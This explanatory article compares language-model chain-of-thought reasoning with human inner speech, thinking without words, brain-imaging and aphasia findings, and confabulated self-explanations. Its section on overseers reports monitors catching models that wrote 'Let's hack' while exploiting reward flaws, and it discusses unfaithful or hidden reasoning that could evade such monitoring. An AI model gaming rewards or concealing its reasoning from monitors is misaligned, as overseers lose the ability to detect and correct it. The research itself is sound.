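# Human inner speech and confabulated explanations compared with written and hidden reasoning in language models

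## Written reasoning, hidden reasoning and the human comparison

A large language model can write out its reasoning before it gives an answer. This text looks much like the notes of a person thinking aloud, so researchers often turn to findings about people from psychology and neuroscience. People often think without words. They also confabulate, which means they give false reasons for their own behaviour without knowing it or meaning to deceive anyone. Researchers cite both findings when they argue about whether a model's written reasoning reflects the computation that produces its answer, and about what readers would lose if the reasoning moved from the text into the numbers inside the model.

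### How a model comes to write its reasoning

A language model's basic operation is to predict the next token, a whole word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Given "To be or not to", for example, a model might assign the highest probability to "be" (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). The network first turns each input token into a vector, a list of numbers, and a stack of layers then revises these vectors. At each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes into each token's vector some information from other tokens, weighted by their relevance. In this way, the vector for "it" in "The student chose the class because it was easy" can come to carry information about the class. Nearly all leading language models use this design, which is called a transformer.

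The vector at a given layer and position is a hidden state, also called an activation. One run of the network from input to next-token prediction is a forward pass, during which the model writes nothing out. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, put the last step of the pass in a form equivalent to

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t)$$

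Here $h_t$ is the last layer's hidden state at the latest position $t$. The matrix $W$ turns it into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The system then picks a token, appends it to the input and runs the network again.

A language model loses much of the information in a hidden state when it turns that state into a token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a model whose hidden states have 5,280 numbers each and whose vocabulary has 65,536 tokens. A single written token from this model can carry at most 16 bits, because it is a choice among 65,536 options.

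A chain of thought is the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer, using the same loop that produces any other text. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. A typical model writes that it needs the third side, works out that this is the square root of 169, writes "13", and adds 5, 12 and 13 to get 30. By the time it writes "30", the "13" is part of its input, along with the question. Without the written steps, the model would have to get from the question to "30" with no intermediate result in its input.

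The loop matters more for long calculations than this small example suggests. A forward pass goes through the layers from bottom to top. Attention lets later positions read hidden states that lower layers produced at earlier positions, so written tokens are not the only way to carry information forward. But a result computed near the top of the network can get back to the bottom only by being written as a token and read in again as input. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that in a transformer any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must pass through the chain of thought at some point, and they describe the text as a form of working memory. They add that this does not guarantee that a human can understand what the tokens carry.

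People first got models to write chains of thought with prompts such as "think step by step". Since OpenAI's o1 model of 2024, developers have also trained "reasoning models" to do this without being asked. In the purest version of that training, reward depends only on the final answer, so the reasoning text takes whatever form helps the model reach high-scoring answers.

Latent reasoning is intermediate reasoning that a model does in hidden states instead of written text. Ordinary models do some of it within a forward pass. Experimental models do more, either by feeding a hidden state back in where a written token would go or by running the same layers many times before writing anything. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what caused the answer.

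### Why overseers read the text

Developers and safety researchers read a model's chain of thought for signs of bad reasoning or deception because it is usually in plain English, while hidden states are hard to interpret. Korbak and colleagues, some forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, describe an automated monitor that reads this text and flags suspicious cases. Developers can then block the response, substitute a safer action or look more closely. Such monitors have flagged models that wrote phrases like "Let's hack" while exploiting flaws in their reward functions.

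A confession of that sort is useful however the text relates to the computation. Innocent-looking text is harder to interpret. If a task is too hard for the model to do without working through it in text, a harmless chain of thought is some evidence of harmless reasoning, although Korbak and colleagues point out that the incriminating part might still be hidden. If the model could have done the work in its hidden states, a harmless chain of thought is only weak evidence. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the *necessity* to think out loud from the *propensity* to do so, and they acknowledge that nobody knows which explains the successes of monitoring so far.

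Researchers outside AI safety also rely on written reasoning. Barez and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort 1,000 papers on chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025 by how heavily each relied on the text as an explanation. It classed 21.7% as having built a method or a safety argument that would fail if the text did not reflect the model's computation. Among 35 papers on medical AI, 14 were in this group. The overall figure may be somewhat high. A human classified 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and the two agreed to within one step on a five-step scale for 80% of them. In most of the disagreements, GPT-4o had rated the paper as relying on the text more heavily than the human did.

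The public mostly does not see the raw text of models' reasoning. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, OpenAI has kept its reasoning models' raw chains of thought private since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy. When OpenAI announced a mathematical proof in 2026, it released a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning.

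### Words as report and words as part of the process

A woman multiplying 47 by 6 mutters, "Six forties are 240, six sevens are 42, 282." Later a friend asks why she liked a stranger at a party, and she says he was funny and seemed to listen. The muttering does some of the arithmetic, but her answer is an account of a liking she already had when the friend asked. An eavesdropper might still take both as a view into her mind.

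Discussions of chain of thought compare it to both situations, often without saying which one they mean. The text may be like her answer about the stranger, a verbal report of a process that happened elsewhere. Or it may be like the muttering, in which case the words are part of the thinking and the human counterpart is inner speech, which *Inner Speech* (Fernyhough, 2026) defines as "the silent conversation with the self that many people report".

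The two comparisons predict different things, most clearly when the words are wrong. If she mutters "two hundred and thirty" by mistake while doing the sum and carries on, she gets the wrong answer, 272. If she gives her friend the wrong reason for liking the man, perhaps because she really likes him for his resemblance to her brother, she still likes him. She may also lose her place in the sum if something stops her from muttering, but she will like the man just as much if her friend never asks why.

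The words can also be wrong in different ways. "Two hundred and forty" is a step in a calculation, not a claim about her mind, so it can only be right or wrong as arithmetic. "Because he was funny" is a claim about a cause, and it can be false even if the man was very funny. To check it, an observer needs evidence beyond her answer. An eavesdropper can learn more from the muttering, because the result depends on it, but some of the process is still hidden. For example, people don't mutter how they know that six sevens are forty-two.

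A researcher can test this contrast on the triangle problem by stopping the model after it has written "13", changing that to "14", and letting it continue. The answer should change to 31 if the text is part of the process, and stay at 30 if the text only accompanies a computation that has already reached that answer. Researchers do make such edits, and Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, finds in the literature that the role of the text varies sharply from task to task.

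A chain of thought looks like thinking aloud because it comes before the answer, but that order doesn't prove that it is, since a person can also make up her mind at once and compose her reasons before she announces the decision. A single text can also mix the two. In Wang's view, reasoning happens mainly in hidden states, and the written text sometimes reports a conclusion already reached there and sometimes changes it. Wang treats this as the default for ordinary cases and makes an exception for systems that force the answer to depend on the written steps, for example by passing them to a separate solver program. Wang calls the text in those systems "constitutive" of the reasoning.

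Written reasoning may also help a model in a way that fits neither comparison well. Writing more tokens gives a model more forward passes, and on some tasks meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, has helped about as much as sentences do. In that case the tokens would be part of the process, but their meaning would contribute little or nothing. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Quanta Magazine that reasoning text is like words people mumble to jog their memory, where it hardly matters which words they are. He is still comparing the text to talking to oneself, but his comparison gives an overseer no reason to believe what the text says.

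### Who compares models with people, and to what end

Barez and colleagues make the fullest use of the human findings. They argue that a chain of thought does not count as an explanation of a model's answer until someone has checked it by other means. In their view, the text should name all the causally important factors and correctly describe how these led to the answer, but it need not record every internal computation. They think current models often fall short. One reason they give is that a transformer works on many things in parallel, while a text goes one step at a time. For 24 ÷ 3, a model may at once recall the fact, recognise an entry in the eight times table and compute the quotient, and then write an account of long division. They acknowledge that the evidence for this comes mostly from smaller models.

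In an appendix, they compare the chain of thought with human cases. They cite the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who showed that people often give plausible but inaccurate explanations of their decisions, and they imagine a shopper who lists sensible reasons for buying a product when subtle cues in the surroundings drove the choice. They also cite studies of split-brain patients, whose cerebral hemispheres have been surgically disconnected. In these patients, the hemisphere that dominates language makes up explanations for actions that the other hemisphere began. The third comparison is with the ordinary stream of consciousness, which people experience as one sequence although the brain works in parallel. All three comparisons treat the chain of thought as a report that simplifies or misrepresents processes elsewhere.

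Barez and colleagues draw a caution and some ideas for engineers from the parallels. The ideas come from how the human brain responds to its own mistakes. The anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain, produces error signals when it detects a conflict, and these can prompt a person to slow down or change strategy. The researchers suggest that a model might likewise forecast where its chain of thought is heading and compare the forecast with the answer it gives. They concede that such a monitor could be as fallible as the process it monitors.

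They warn readers not to anthropomorphise language models and do not claim that the models think like humans. They call the human phenomena only "conceptually similar", and they label both the split-brain and stream-of-consciousness analogies speculative.

They also address an objection raised by the same human findings, that it may seem unfair to demand faithfulness of a machine if people rationalise too. They give three reasons for keeping the demand. First, in critical fields, others can cross-examine a person's account against documents and licences, while papers often use chains of thought without any such check. Second, people do not normally undergo training that separates their real thoughts from what they say, but training can do this to a model, by design or by accident. Third, the law and ordinary morality forbid the arbitrary inspection of a person's thoughts, while researchers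 are free to look at a model's hidden states. These reasons concern what one may ask of a model, and they would hold even if models and people produced false explanations in quite different ways.

Barez and colleagues also discuss the rival view that on hard tasks the written text is necessary computation and the answer causally depends on it. They respond by judging faithfulness task by task instead of assuming it is always absent. Their paper therefore includes both comparisons, although its appendix on human cognition develops only the comparison with reports.

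In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) criticise a tool that translates hidden states into English sentences. They liken both its output and the chain of thought to human introspective reports, to argue that a coherent account may still be wrong. They add that people can often correctly report what they had in mind but still be mistaken about why they reached a conclusion. In *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, Šekrst (2026) starts from theories that consciousness consists partly of an inner narrative that imperfectly tracks the underlying computation. On such theories, a perfectly faithful chain of thought would be a worse candidate for conscious narration than an unfaithful one.

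Buckner's *The Talking of the Bot with Itself* proposes language models as components of larger systems, in which they could perform some of the roles that inner speech plays in human development and problem-solving. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) likens the hidden monologue of reasoning models to what people report going through when they reflect on their own states. This combines the comparisons with inner speech and self-report, since such a monologue would be both.

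Researchers who build latent-reasoning models instead emphasise that much human thought happens without words. Geiping and colleagues observe that a substantial amount of thought happens "before the first word of an answer is uttered", and they hope that reasoning in hidden states will capture abilities that people find hard to verbalise, such as spatial thinking and physical intuition. Hao and colleagues cite brain-imaging studies in which the language network, a set of areas that respond selectively to language, stayed largely inactive while people reasoned. They also cite research suggesting that language evolved to suit communication better than reasoning. They argue that most tokens in a chain of thought serve only fluency and a few require hard planning, yet a model uses nearly the same computation on each. They think it would be better to let the model reason without the constraint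 of language and translate into words only when necessary.

Their proposal makes sense only if written tokens are part of the reasoning, since there would be little point in replacing a report with something faster. Korbak and colleagues value the text for the same reason, and they warn that models with latent reasoning might not need to verbalise any of their thoughts. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) lists the adoption of latent reasoning among the changes that could end human-readable reasoning. The case for latent reasoning is appealing partly because of the brain scans, so it matters which tasks people did in the scanner.

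## Inner speech and thinking without words

Some people say they hardly ever hear an inner voice, and brain scans of people solving logic problems show little extra activity in the language network. Both findings support the idea that people can think without words, but the first is about how thinking feels and the second is about which brain areas are involved. A person could reason with her language areas without noticing any words, or she could hear an inner commentary that doesn't affect the result.

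### Speech turned inward

Inner speech ranges from a silent argument with an absent colleague to a single word that comes to mind in a shop. A 2015 review by Ben Alderson-Day and Charles Fernyhough describes psychologists' explanations of where it comes from and what it is for.

The most influential account of the origin of inner speech comes from the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky. He thought that children first use language with other people, for example when a parent talks them through a jigsaw puzzle. Later they talk aloud to themselves while doing the puzzle alone, which psychologists now call private speech. Finally the talk becomes silent. John B. Watson, who founded behaviourism, also traced inner speech to talking aloud, but he thought the child's speech simply got quieter, first a whisper and then nothing an observer could hear. Vygotsky thought its form changed too.

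The grammar of inner speech gets shorter, because the thinker already knows what she is thinking about and can leave it out. Words also gather private associations. A woman who tells a friend that she has an interview is referring to an appointment, but when she says "interview" silently to herself, the word may carry her nerves, her hopes for the job and the need to prepare. Fernyhough has since distinguished *condensed* inner speech, which these changes have left with little of the sound of speech, from *expanded* inner speech, which keeps the sound and turn-taking of a conversation. He proposed that people normally use the condensed form and switch to the expanded one under stress or when a task is hard.

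Researchers have good evidence for part of this account. Nearly all children go through a stage of private speech, and how much they use it is related to how hard the task is and how well they do it. Some still talk aloud to themselves as adults. Condensation is harder to study because it happens after the speech has gone silent. Researchers can use questionnaires to ask people whether their verbal thoughts are shorter than their speech, but they can't hear those thoughts to check. If Vygotsky was right about condensation, even a perfect recording of someone's inner speech would often mean little to anyone else. For example, a listener who heard only "interview" would not know whether the woman was looking forward to it.

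### Keeping words in mind

Psychologists have the clearest evidence for a modest use of inner speech, keeping words in working memory. Working memory is the ability to keep information available during a task, such as a set of directions while walking around a new building. Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed that it has several parts, one of which, the phonological loop, deals with the sounds of words. Sounds in the loop fade within a second or two unless the person silently repeats them.

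Experimenters test the role of inner speech in memory by interfering with it. When people memorise a list of words while repeating the days of the week aloud, a technique called articulatory suppression, their recall gets worse. Tapping out a spatial pattern instead has little effect on memory for words but harms memory for visual and spatial material. People also remember fewer words when the words take longer to say, and they mix up words that sound alike. They make the same mix-ups with things they have only seen, if they rehearsed the names. These mistakes would be unlikely if people stored the items by meaning or appearance.

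People in these experiments do worse when something stops them from rehearsing, so the silent words are part of the process, like muttering while working out 47 × 6. It is less certain that inner speech helps as much with harder thinking. In one study, children who talked themselves through the Tower of London, a planning puzzle that involves moving rings between poles to match a target arrangement, also had more trouble remembering words that sound alike. This suggests that these children used words both to plan and to remember, but the correlation doesn't show that the words improved their planning.

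Alderson-Day and Fernyhough point out that the two traditions have asked different questions about inner speech. Working memory researchers mostly want to know what it is necessary for, while Vygotsky's followers want to know how people use it to improve abilities they might well have without it. This distinction makes much of the later argument about language and reasoning easier to follow, since a tool can be useful without being necessary.

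### How often people talk to themselves

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt has tried to measure how often people use inner speech. In his method, descriptive experience sampling, participants carry a device that beeps at random moments. At each beep, they note what was in their experience just before it, and an interviewer later goes through the notes with them in detail. Langland-Hassan, Faries and colleagues (2015), in *Inner speech deficits in people with aphasia* (aphasia is a loss of language ability after brain damage), report that random sampling of this sort finds inner speech 20% of the time on average. Some people report it almost constantly, and others report none.

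A similar share of samples, about 22%, contain what Hurlburt calls unsymbolised thinking, in which a person thinks something definite but is aware of no words or images that express it. One participant was wondering whether her friend would arrive in a car or a pickup truck, and she experienced the whole question at once, without words or images of either vehicle.

Philosophers disagree about what happens when a person reports thinking without words. Her brain may be doing just what it does during inner speech, except that she isn't conscious of any sounds. Or she may really be thinking in a different, more abstract form. We can't tell which from her report, because in either case she would honestly say that she noticed no words.

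Critics of the sampling method suspect that participants learn from the long interviews to describe their experience in the interviewer's terms. Its results also sometimes contradict questionnaires about how often people talk to themselves in general. But people answering a questionnaire must sum up thousands of moments, most of which they have forgotten, while Hurlburt's participants only have to remember the last moment before the beep.

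### People who report little inner speech

Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) asked whether people who report less inner speech perform differently. They recruited 47 people with high scores for inner speech and 46 with low scores from 1,037 students and online workers who had filled in a questionnaire about how they think. One topic it covered was working through problems as a conversation with oneself. Both groups did the same four tasks.

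In the first task, participants saw five words one after another and typed them in order. With ordinary, unrelated words, the high group averaged 4.19 correct and the low group 3.69. In the second task, participants saw two pictures and judged whether the names of the objects rhymed, as "bone" and "cone" do. For rhymes with similar spellings, the high group was right 92% of the time and the low group 84%. For rhymes such as "drawer" and "door", the high group was right 84% of the time and the low group 78%. The low group was not reliably slower. On both tasks, the gap disappeared among people who said they had talked out loud, which suggests that speech helped whether silent or aloud.

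The other two tasks showed no reliable difference. In one, participants had to alternate between adding 3 and subtracting 3, sometimes with nothing on the screen to remind them which came next. Earlier experiments had found that articulatory suppression makes this harder when there is no reminder, so people seem to use silent words to keep track. Yet without a reminder, the low group did almost as well as the high group, at 93% against 95%. Nedergaard and Lupyan conclude that people with little inner speech may have found another method that works equally well. If so, the earlier experiments showed that people who talk to themselves rely on inner speech when they switch tasks, but they are much weaker evidence that the task requires it.

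In the last task, participants judged whether two silhouettes of cats or dogs were identical. People take longer to notice that two cats differ than that a cat and a dog differ, perhaps because they label both cats "cat" in their heads. If inner speech caused the delay, the low group should have had a shorter delay, but it was the same in both groups.

The two tasks on which inner speech mattered both involved the order or sounds of words. The study was small enough to miss modest effects on the other two tasks, and Nedergaard and Lupyan did not preregister their analysis. The groups may also have differed in something else, such as conscientiousness, although a general difference like that should have affected all four tasks.

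Nedergaard and Lupyan proposed the name *anendophasia* for a lack of inner speech. In *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, Lind (2025) accepts that their results are an original contribution but argues that they provide no compelling evidence of anyone without inner speech. Nedergaard and Lupyan themselves say that many people in their low-inner-speech group reported having some. Another of their results fits Lind's objection. They had expected words that sound alike to cause less confusion for people with little inner speech. But the low group recalled on average 0.67 fewer similar-sounding words than unrelated words, and the high group 0.76 fewer, and the difference between the groups was not reliable. Since psychologists treat this confusion as a sign of silent rehearsal, the low group may have been rehearsing the words much as everyone else does.

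Nedergaard and Lupyan argue that people who report little or no inner speech are "not just confabulating", because their reports go with measurable differences in performance. These differences suggest that the reports reflect something real, but they don't show that anyone lacks inner speech entirely. Someone who uses inner speech less than most people, or notices it less, could get the same scores and sincerely say that she never uses it.

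Both sides of the dispute cite findings from Hurlburt's sampling method, and he replied to both in a 2026 commentary, *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example*. He argues that anendophasia is an experience, not a construct, which is a theoretical quantity, such as intelligence, that psychologists can't observe directly. Researchers validate a construct by checking that it predicts what it should, as Nedergaard and Lupyan did with their memory and rhyming tests. Hurlburt's method aims for fidelity, a true description of what someone experienced at a given moment. In his view, no memory score could establish that a person lacks inner speech. A researcher would have to sample her experience carefully many times and never find any.

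### Looking for reasoning in the language network

A person who notices no words while thinking may still be using the brain's language system to reason. Evelina Fedorenko of MIT and her colleagues have studied this question with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. In scans by her group and others, the language network responded strongly to sentences but not to arithmetic, computer code or puzzles about what other people believe. In a 2024 review in *Nature*, Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argued from such findings that language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought.

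Earlier studies had not settled whether abstract logic relies on the brain's language areas. One team compared brain activity during logical inference with activity during a language task, but that kind of language task also activates areas that respond to any mental effort. Another team reported that logic did not activate the language areas, but included no language task to locate those areas. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, tried to settle the question with better scans and tests of two patients. Fedorenko and Piantadosi both worked on the study, so it extends their earlier argument rather than checking it independently.

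Kean and colleagues first located the language network separately in each of 29 adults. In the scanner, each person read sentences and then strings of made-up words. The areas that responded more to the sentences were that person's language areas, and the researchers looked at five of them in the frontal and temporal lobes. They measured how strongly these areas responded to sentences in separate data, so that selecting the areas would not inflate the measurements.

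The participants then did up to three kinds of reasoning. In the induction task, they saw a list of digits turn into another list, such as 5, 7 becoming 7, 5, 7, and tried to work out the rule. They had eight attempts with different lists. The experimenters then revealed the rule, and the participants applied it to two more lists. Applying a known rule takes much less inductive reasoning than working one out, so the difference in brain activity between the two periods should come mostly from the search for the rule.

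The deduction task used short arguments called syllogisms. In an easy one, called *modus ponens*, a large block is never yellow and this block is large, so it isn't yellow. In a harder one, called *modus tollens*, the rule is the same but this block is yellow, so it can't be large. The two forms use nearly the same words, so any extra activity for the harder form should reflect the logic. In half of the arguments, nonsense replaced the key words ("If the tep is ag").

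In the matrix task, people saw four geometric patterns and picked the one that broke the rule. For comparison, they did an easy version in which the odd one out was obvious at a glance, such as one shape among three copies of another.

If people reason in language, the language network should respond more strongly as reasoning gets harder. Kean and colleagues measured the extra response to each harder condition in percent signal change, a standard fMRI unit. The *p* value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect.

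| Task | People | Comparison | Extra response in the language network | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 29 | Sentences against made-up words | 1.55 | < 0.0001 |
| Induction | 17 | Finding the rule against applying it | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Syllogisms | 23 | *Modus tollens* against *modus ponens* | −0.04 | 0.71 |
| Matrices | 17 | Hard patterns against easy ones | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The language network responded slightly more when people were searching for a rule, but the effect was about a sixth the size of the effect for sentences. Even then, it responded no more strongly than it did when people read made-up words. Kean and colleagues interpret this as little or no involvement of the language network. Some participants may have muttered candidate rules to themselves, which could produce such a small effect, but this kind of scan can't distinguish muttering from any other light use of the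 language areas.

For syllogisms, the language areas responded strongly to both forms, about as strongly as to ordinary sentences of similar length. The response was no stronger for the harder form, *modus tollens*, although people took longer over it and made more mistakes. So the language network apparently didn't do the extra work that *modus tollens* demands. Comparing the two forms can't detect a contribution that was the same for both. Kean and colleagues think the whole response came from reading the arguments, and the similar response to sentences without any logic in them supports their view.

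Kean and colleagues also checked that the tasks activated some other part of the brain, since a scan showing no activity anywhere would be poor evidence. Induction and matrices strongly engaged the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas that respond to many kinds of difficult task. Syllogisms did not engage this network but activated a different group of frontal and parietal areas, which the researchers found by searching the whole brain. Reasoning may therefore be several abilities that rely on different brain areas, so a result for one form of reasoning can't be assumed to hold for another.

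### Two patients who lost their language

fMRI can show that an area is active without showing that the person needs it for the task, and it can miss weak or brief activity. Kean and colleagues therefore also tested two men, S.A., aged 78, and G.S., aged 50, who had large lesions in the language areas of the left hemisphere and severe aphasia. Both men scored at or near chance on several tests of grammar. For example, they struggled greatly to work out who did what to whom in a sentence like "The diver splashed the dolphin", where either could have splashed the other.

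The two men did well on paper versions of the reasoning tasks. S.A. worked out 19 of 25 list rules and G.S. 39 of 40, and neither differed reliably from 40 healthy people of similar age. They solved 25 and 26 of 30 problems on a standard matrix test, which put them 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages. These scores would be very hard to explain if a person needed working grammar to find a rule in a list of numbers or a pattern of shapes.

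The study included only two patients, although Kean and colleagues reply that people with such severe aphasia are rare and that milder cases would be less informative, because those patients might still reason with their remaining language. The men could not do the verbal syllogism task, so their deductive ability was tested only through the matrices, which also require induction. The evidence on pure deduction therefore comes only from the scans. The study also did not test reasoning about real situations, such as working out whether a neighbour is lying or how to get three children to different schools on time. Kean and colleagues include problems with more context among the things that researchers should test next.

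Their findings are also compatible with structured thought. Reasoning without English could use something like a code with its own symbols and rules, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed with his "language of thought". Others suggest that people build a mental model of the situation, almost like a diagram, or rely on templates from past experience. Kean and colleagues favour a version of Fodor's idea in which the symbols also carry probabilities, but they didn't design the experiments to choose among these theories.

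### Why many people with aphasia reason worse

Other researchers have found that losing language goes with losing some ability to reason. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) draws on the records of 60 people who had had a stroke in the left hemisphere, 37 of whom had aphasia. On a test of arranging pictures to tell a story, the people with aphasia scored 35% on average and the others 61%. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, time since the stroke and the size of the damage. The two groups were much closer on a face-matching test, at 81% and 84%.

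A larger set of 81 records included scores from a test in which people sort cards by a rule that the examiner changes without warning. Patients with aphasia completed an average of 2.6 of the 6 rounds, compared with 4.4 for those without aphasia. The patients who had the most trouble understanding language did worst.

Baldo and colleagues believe that language supports reasoning in particular, and they point out that the gap was not reliable on another picture test, which asked people to spot what was missing from a drawing. Their own figures make this less clear. By the test's published norms, 19% of the patients with aphasia were significantly impaired at finding what was missing, which needs less reasoning, compared with 14% at arranging the story.

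Kean and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for the whole pattern. The language areas lie close to areas with other functions, so a stroke that damages someone's language is likely to damage a neighbouring area needed for reasoning too, and a bigger stroke will impair both more. In Baldo's first group, the damage was about four times as large in the patients with aphasia as in the others. Adjusting for the total size of the damage helps, but doesn't take account of which neighbouring areas it reached. Damage to neighbouring areas can't explain why S.A. and G.S. still reasoned normally despite severe damage to their language, so their cases are stronger evidence on whether adults need language to reason. The group studies may still be a better guide to what usually happens to someone who loses language.

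Baldo and colleagues suspect that some patients with language impairments have trouble reasoning because they have lost inner speech. They quote the neuroanatomist Jill Bolte Taylor, who lost her language and inner voice after a stroke and described a "dramatic silence" in her head. She could still think in pictures but found it harder to reason through problems. The researchers suggest that patients who mainly have trouble producing speech reason better than patients who can't understand it because they often keep some inner speech.

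Langland-Hassan and colleagues tested 11 people with aphasia whose main difficulty was producing speech. The patients looked at pairs of pictures and judged silently whether the names rhymed. They got 21.6 of 40 right on average, which is close to guessing, while healthy people got 36.4. When an experimenter said the words aloud, the same patients got 8.7 out of 10 right. On the usual interpretation of this task, their inner speech was badly impaired. Their silent rhyming scores showed no reliable relation to their scores on a test of planning and mental flexibility, although a study of 11 people could easily miss one. Langland-Hassan and colleagues add that silent rhyme judgement may take more than inner speech, since some people might be able to say words to themselves but not compare their sounds.

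### What happens when people can't talk to themselves

Experiments on healthy people avoid the problem of lesions. Baldo and colleagues cite several in which people did worse on reasoning tasks while repeating irrelevant syllables. Tapping a rhythm impaired their performance much less, though it should have done as much harm if simple distraction were the cause. They conclude that talking silently helps people reason.

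Kean and colleagues are not convinced by this literature. They say experimenters need to show that tapping is as hard as repeating syllables when people do each task alone, and that tapping interferes with some other task. Otherwise, repeating syllables may just be the more demanding distraction. They also argue that repeating syllables mainly occupies the brain areas used to plan and hear speech sounds, which are different from the areas used for words and grammar. So even a well-designed experiment of this kind would not show that people reason in sentences.

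This last argument is a persuasive defence of their own position, but it barely affects the claim about inner speech. Experiments with word lists show that silent rehearsal depends on speech sounds. If repeating syllables blocks rehearsal and reasoning suffers, then rehearsal was helping, perhaps by keeping the premises or the last rule available while another part of the brain did the reasoning, which could still be wordless.

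### Whether people need language to learn to reason

S.A. and G.S. had used language for decades before their injuries, and so had everyone in the scanner. Kean and colleagues state that their study doesn't test whether children need language to learn to reason, and the evidence on this is mixed. Some developmental psychologists report that babies too young to talk can already reason by elimination. For example, if a toy is in one of two cups and not in the first, they expect it in the second. Others find that children still fail simple problems of this form at two and a half. This may be because they need language to solve them, or only because the tests demand more attention and self-control than small children have.

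Adults who missed out on language as children are very rare. Baldo and colleagues describe one, a woman they call Chelsea, who was born deaf in a rural area and had almost no access to language until she received hearing aids at 32. She then learned many words but hardly any grammar. On a matrix test, she solved all the items that only required her to complete a visual pattern, but just 20% of those that required her to work out how the shapes were related. She was average or better at copying designs with blocks and doing jigsaws, and her parents and sisters scored normally on the matrices. Chelsea also had no schooling before 32. Baldo and colleagues reply that a lack of schooling should have lowered all her scores. This is reasonable, but school may well teach more about reasoning with abstract relations than about doing jigsaws, so her case can't separate the effects of language from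 those of education.

In *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, Lupyan et al. (2026) base much of their case on how people acquire abilities. They note that deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language struggle to work out what other people believe, whereas adults who develop aphasia mostly keep this ability. That pattern makes sense if people need language to learn about other minds, largely by being told what others think, but can manage without it afterwards. In their view, a specialised language network develops with practice. Low activity in that network while an adult does a task would then be little evidence of whether she could have learned the task without words.

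One proposal is that a vocabulary gives each person thousands of useful ideas that earlier generations worked out. Few people could invent number words on their own, but every child in a numerate culture learns them, and people without number words struggle to represent exact quantities. Experiments also support the proposal, since adults learn named categories more easily than unnamed ones, even when they see the same examples.

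Lupyan and his colleagues cite language models as further evidence. The models learned to do a wide range of tasks by predicting text, and they do better on many of them if they first write out reasoning, which Lupyan et al. call "analogous to inner speech". Lupyan et al. also use the models to question arguments from brain scans. A model may use quite different internal circuits for noun–verb agreement and medical diagnosis, but it would be a mistake to conclude that it could diagnose patients without language, since it learned everything it knows about medicine from text. This is a fair reply to the argument that abilities with separate machinery must be independent. But it doesn't show that human learning works the same way, and Lupyan et al. acknowledge that the models are trained on vastly more language than any person encounters.

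The two camps agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Lupyan et al. describe the *Nature* review as claiming that language's role is "strictly communicative", which is stronger than the review's own word, "primarily". They also say that language can influence thought without people thinking in language. Kean and colleagues accept that language helps people learn abstract ideas, and that words can help people reason by letting them record partial results outside the computation, as digits and diagrams do. The two camps disagree most about how much human reasoning would remain if nobody had ever learned a language, and scans of adults and studies of two patients can't settle that.

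There is strong evidence that adults who already have language don't need it for much of their reasoning. This gives some support to Hao and colleagues' idea that a model's reasoning steps don't have to be sentences. Words can still be useful to people who have them. In Kean's study, G.S. could sometimes draw the rule he had found, and one of his drawings showed that the list had to be reversed. A healthy person might have said "backwards" to herself instead. She would have found the rule without the word, but the word would have helped her remember it for the next list.

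## Experiments in which people give wrong reasons for their behaviour

When G.S. drew the rule he had found, Kean and colleagues could check his drawing against the lists. People's explanations of their own behaviour are harder to check, but an experimenter can change one possible cause and watch what happens. Suppose a shop moves a coat next to the till and twice as many people buy it. The position must have influenced some of them, even if they all say they wanted a warm coat.

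Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed many experiments of this kind and added several of their own. They concluded that people often can't observe the mental process that leads them to a judgment or a choice. When asked why they did something, people work out an answer from theories about what usually causes that kind of behaviour, most of which they share with the people around them. Nisbett and Wilson thought that even correct answers come from theories that happen to fit the case, and not from people looking into their own minds.

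Psychologists already accepted that people can't observe their own memory at work. A man can usually give his mother's maiden name at once, but asked how he remembered it, he can only say that it came to him. He can say much more about why he likes a colleague or took a job. Nisbett and Wilson wanted to explain where these fluent answers come from.

### Stockings and detergent

In one study, interviewers pretending to run a consumer survey asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position might have had an effect, virtually everyone said no, and most seemed to find the question strange.

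Nisbett and Wilson point out that knit, weave and sheerness sound like reasons for liking stockings, while their position on a table doesn't. They discovered the effect of position by accident, after failing to influence people with the smell of the clothes. They aren't sure why it happens, but shoppers may be in the habit of looking around before they decide, which would favour whatever they see last.

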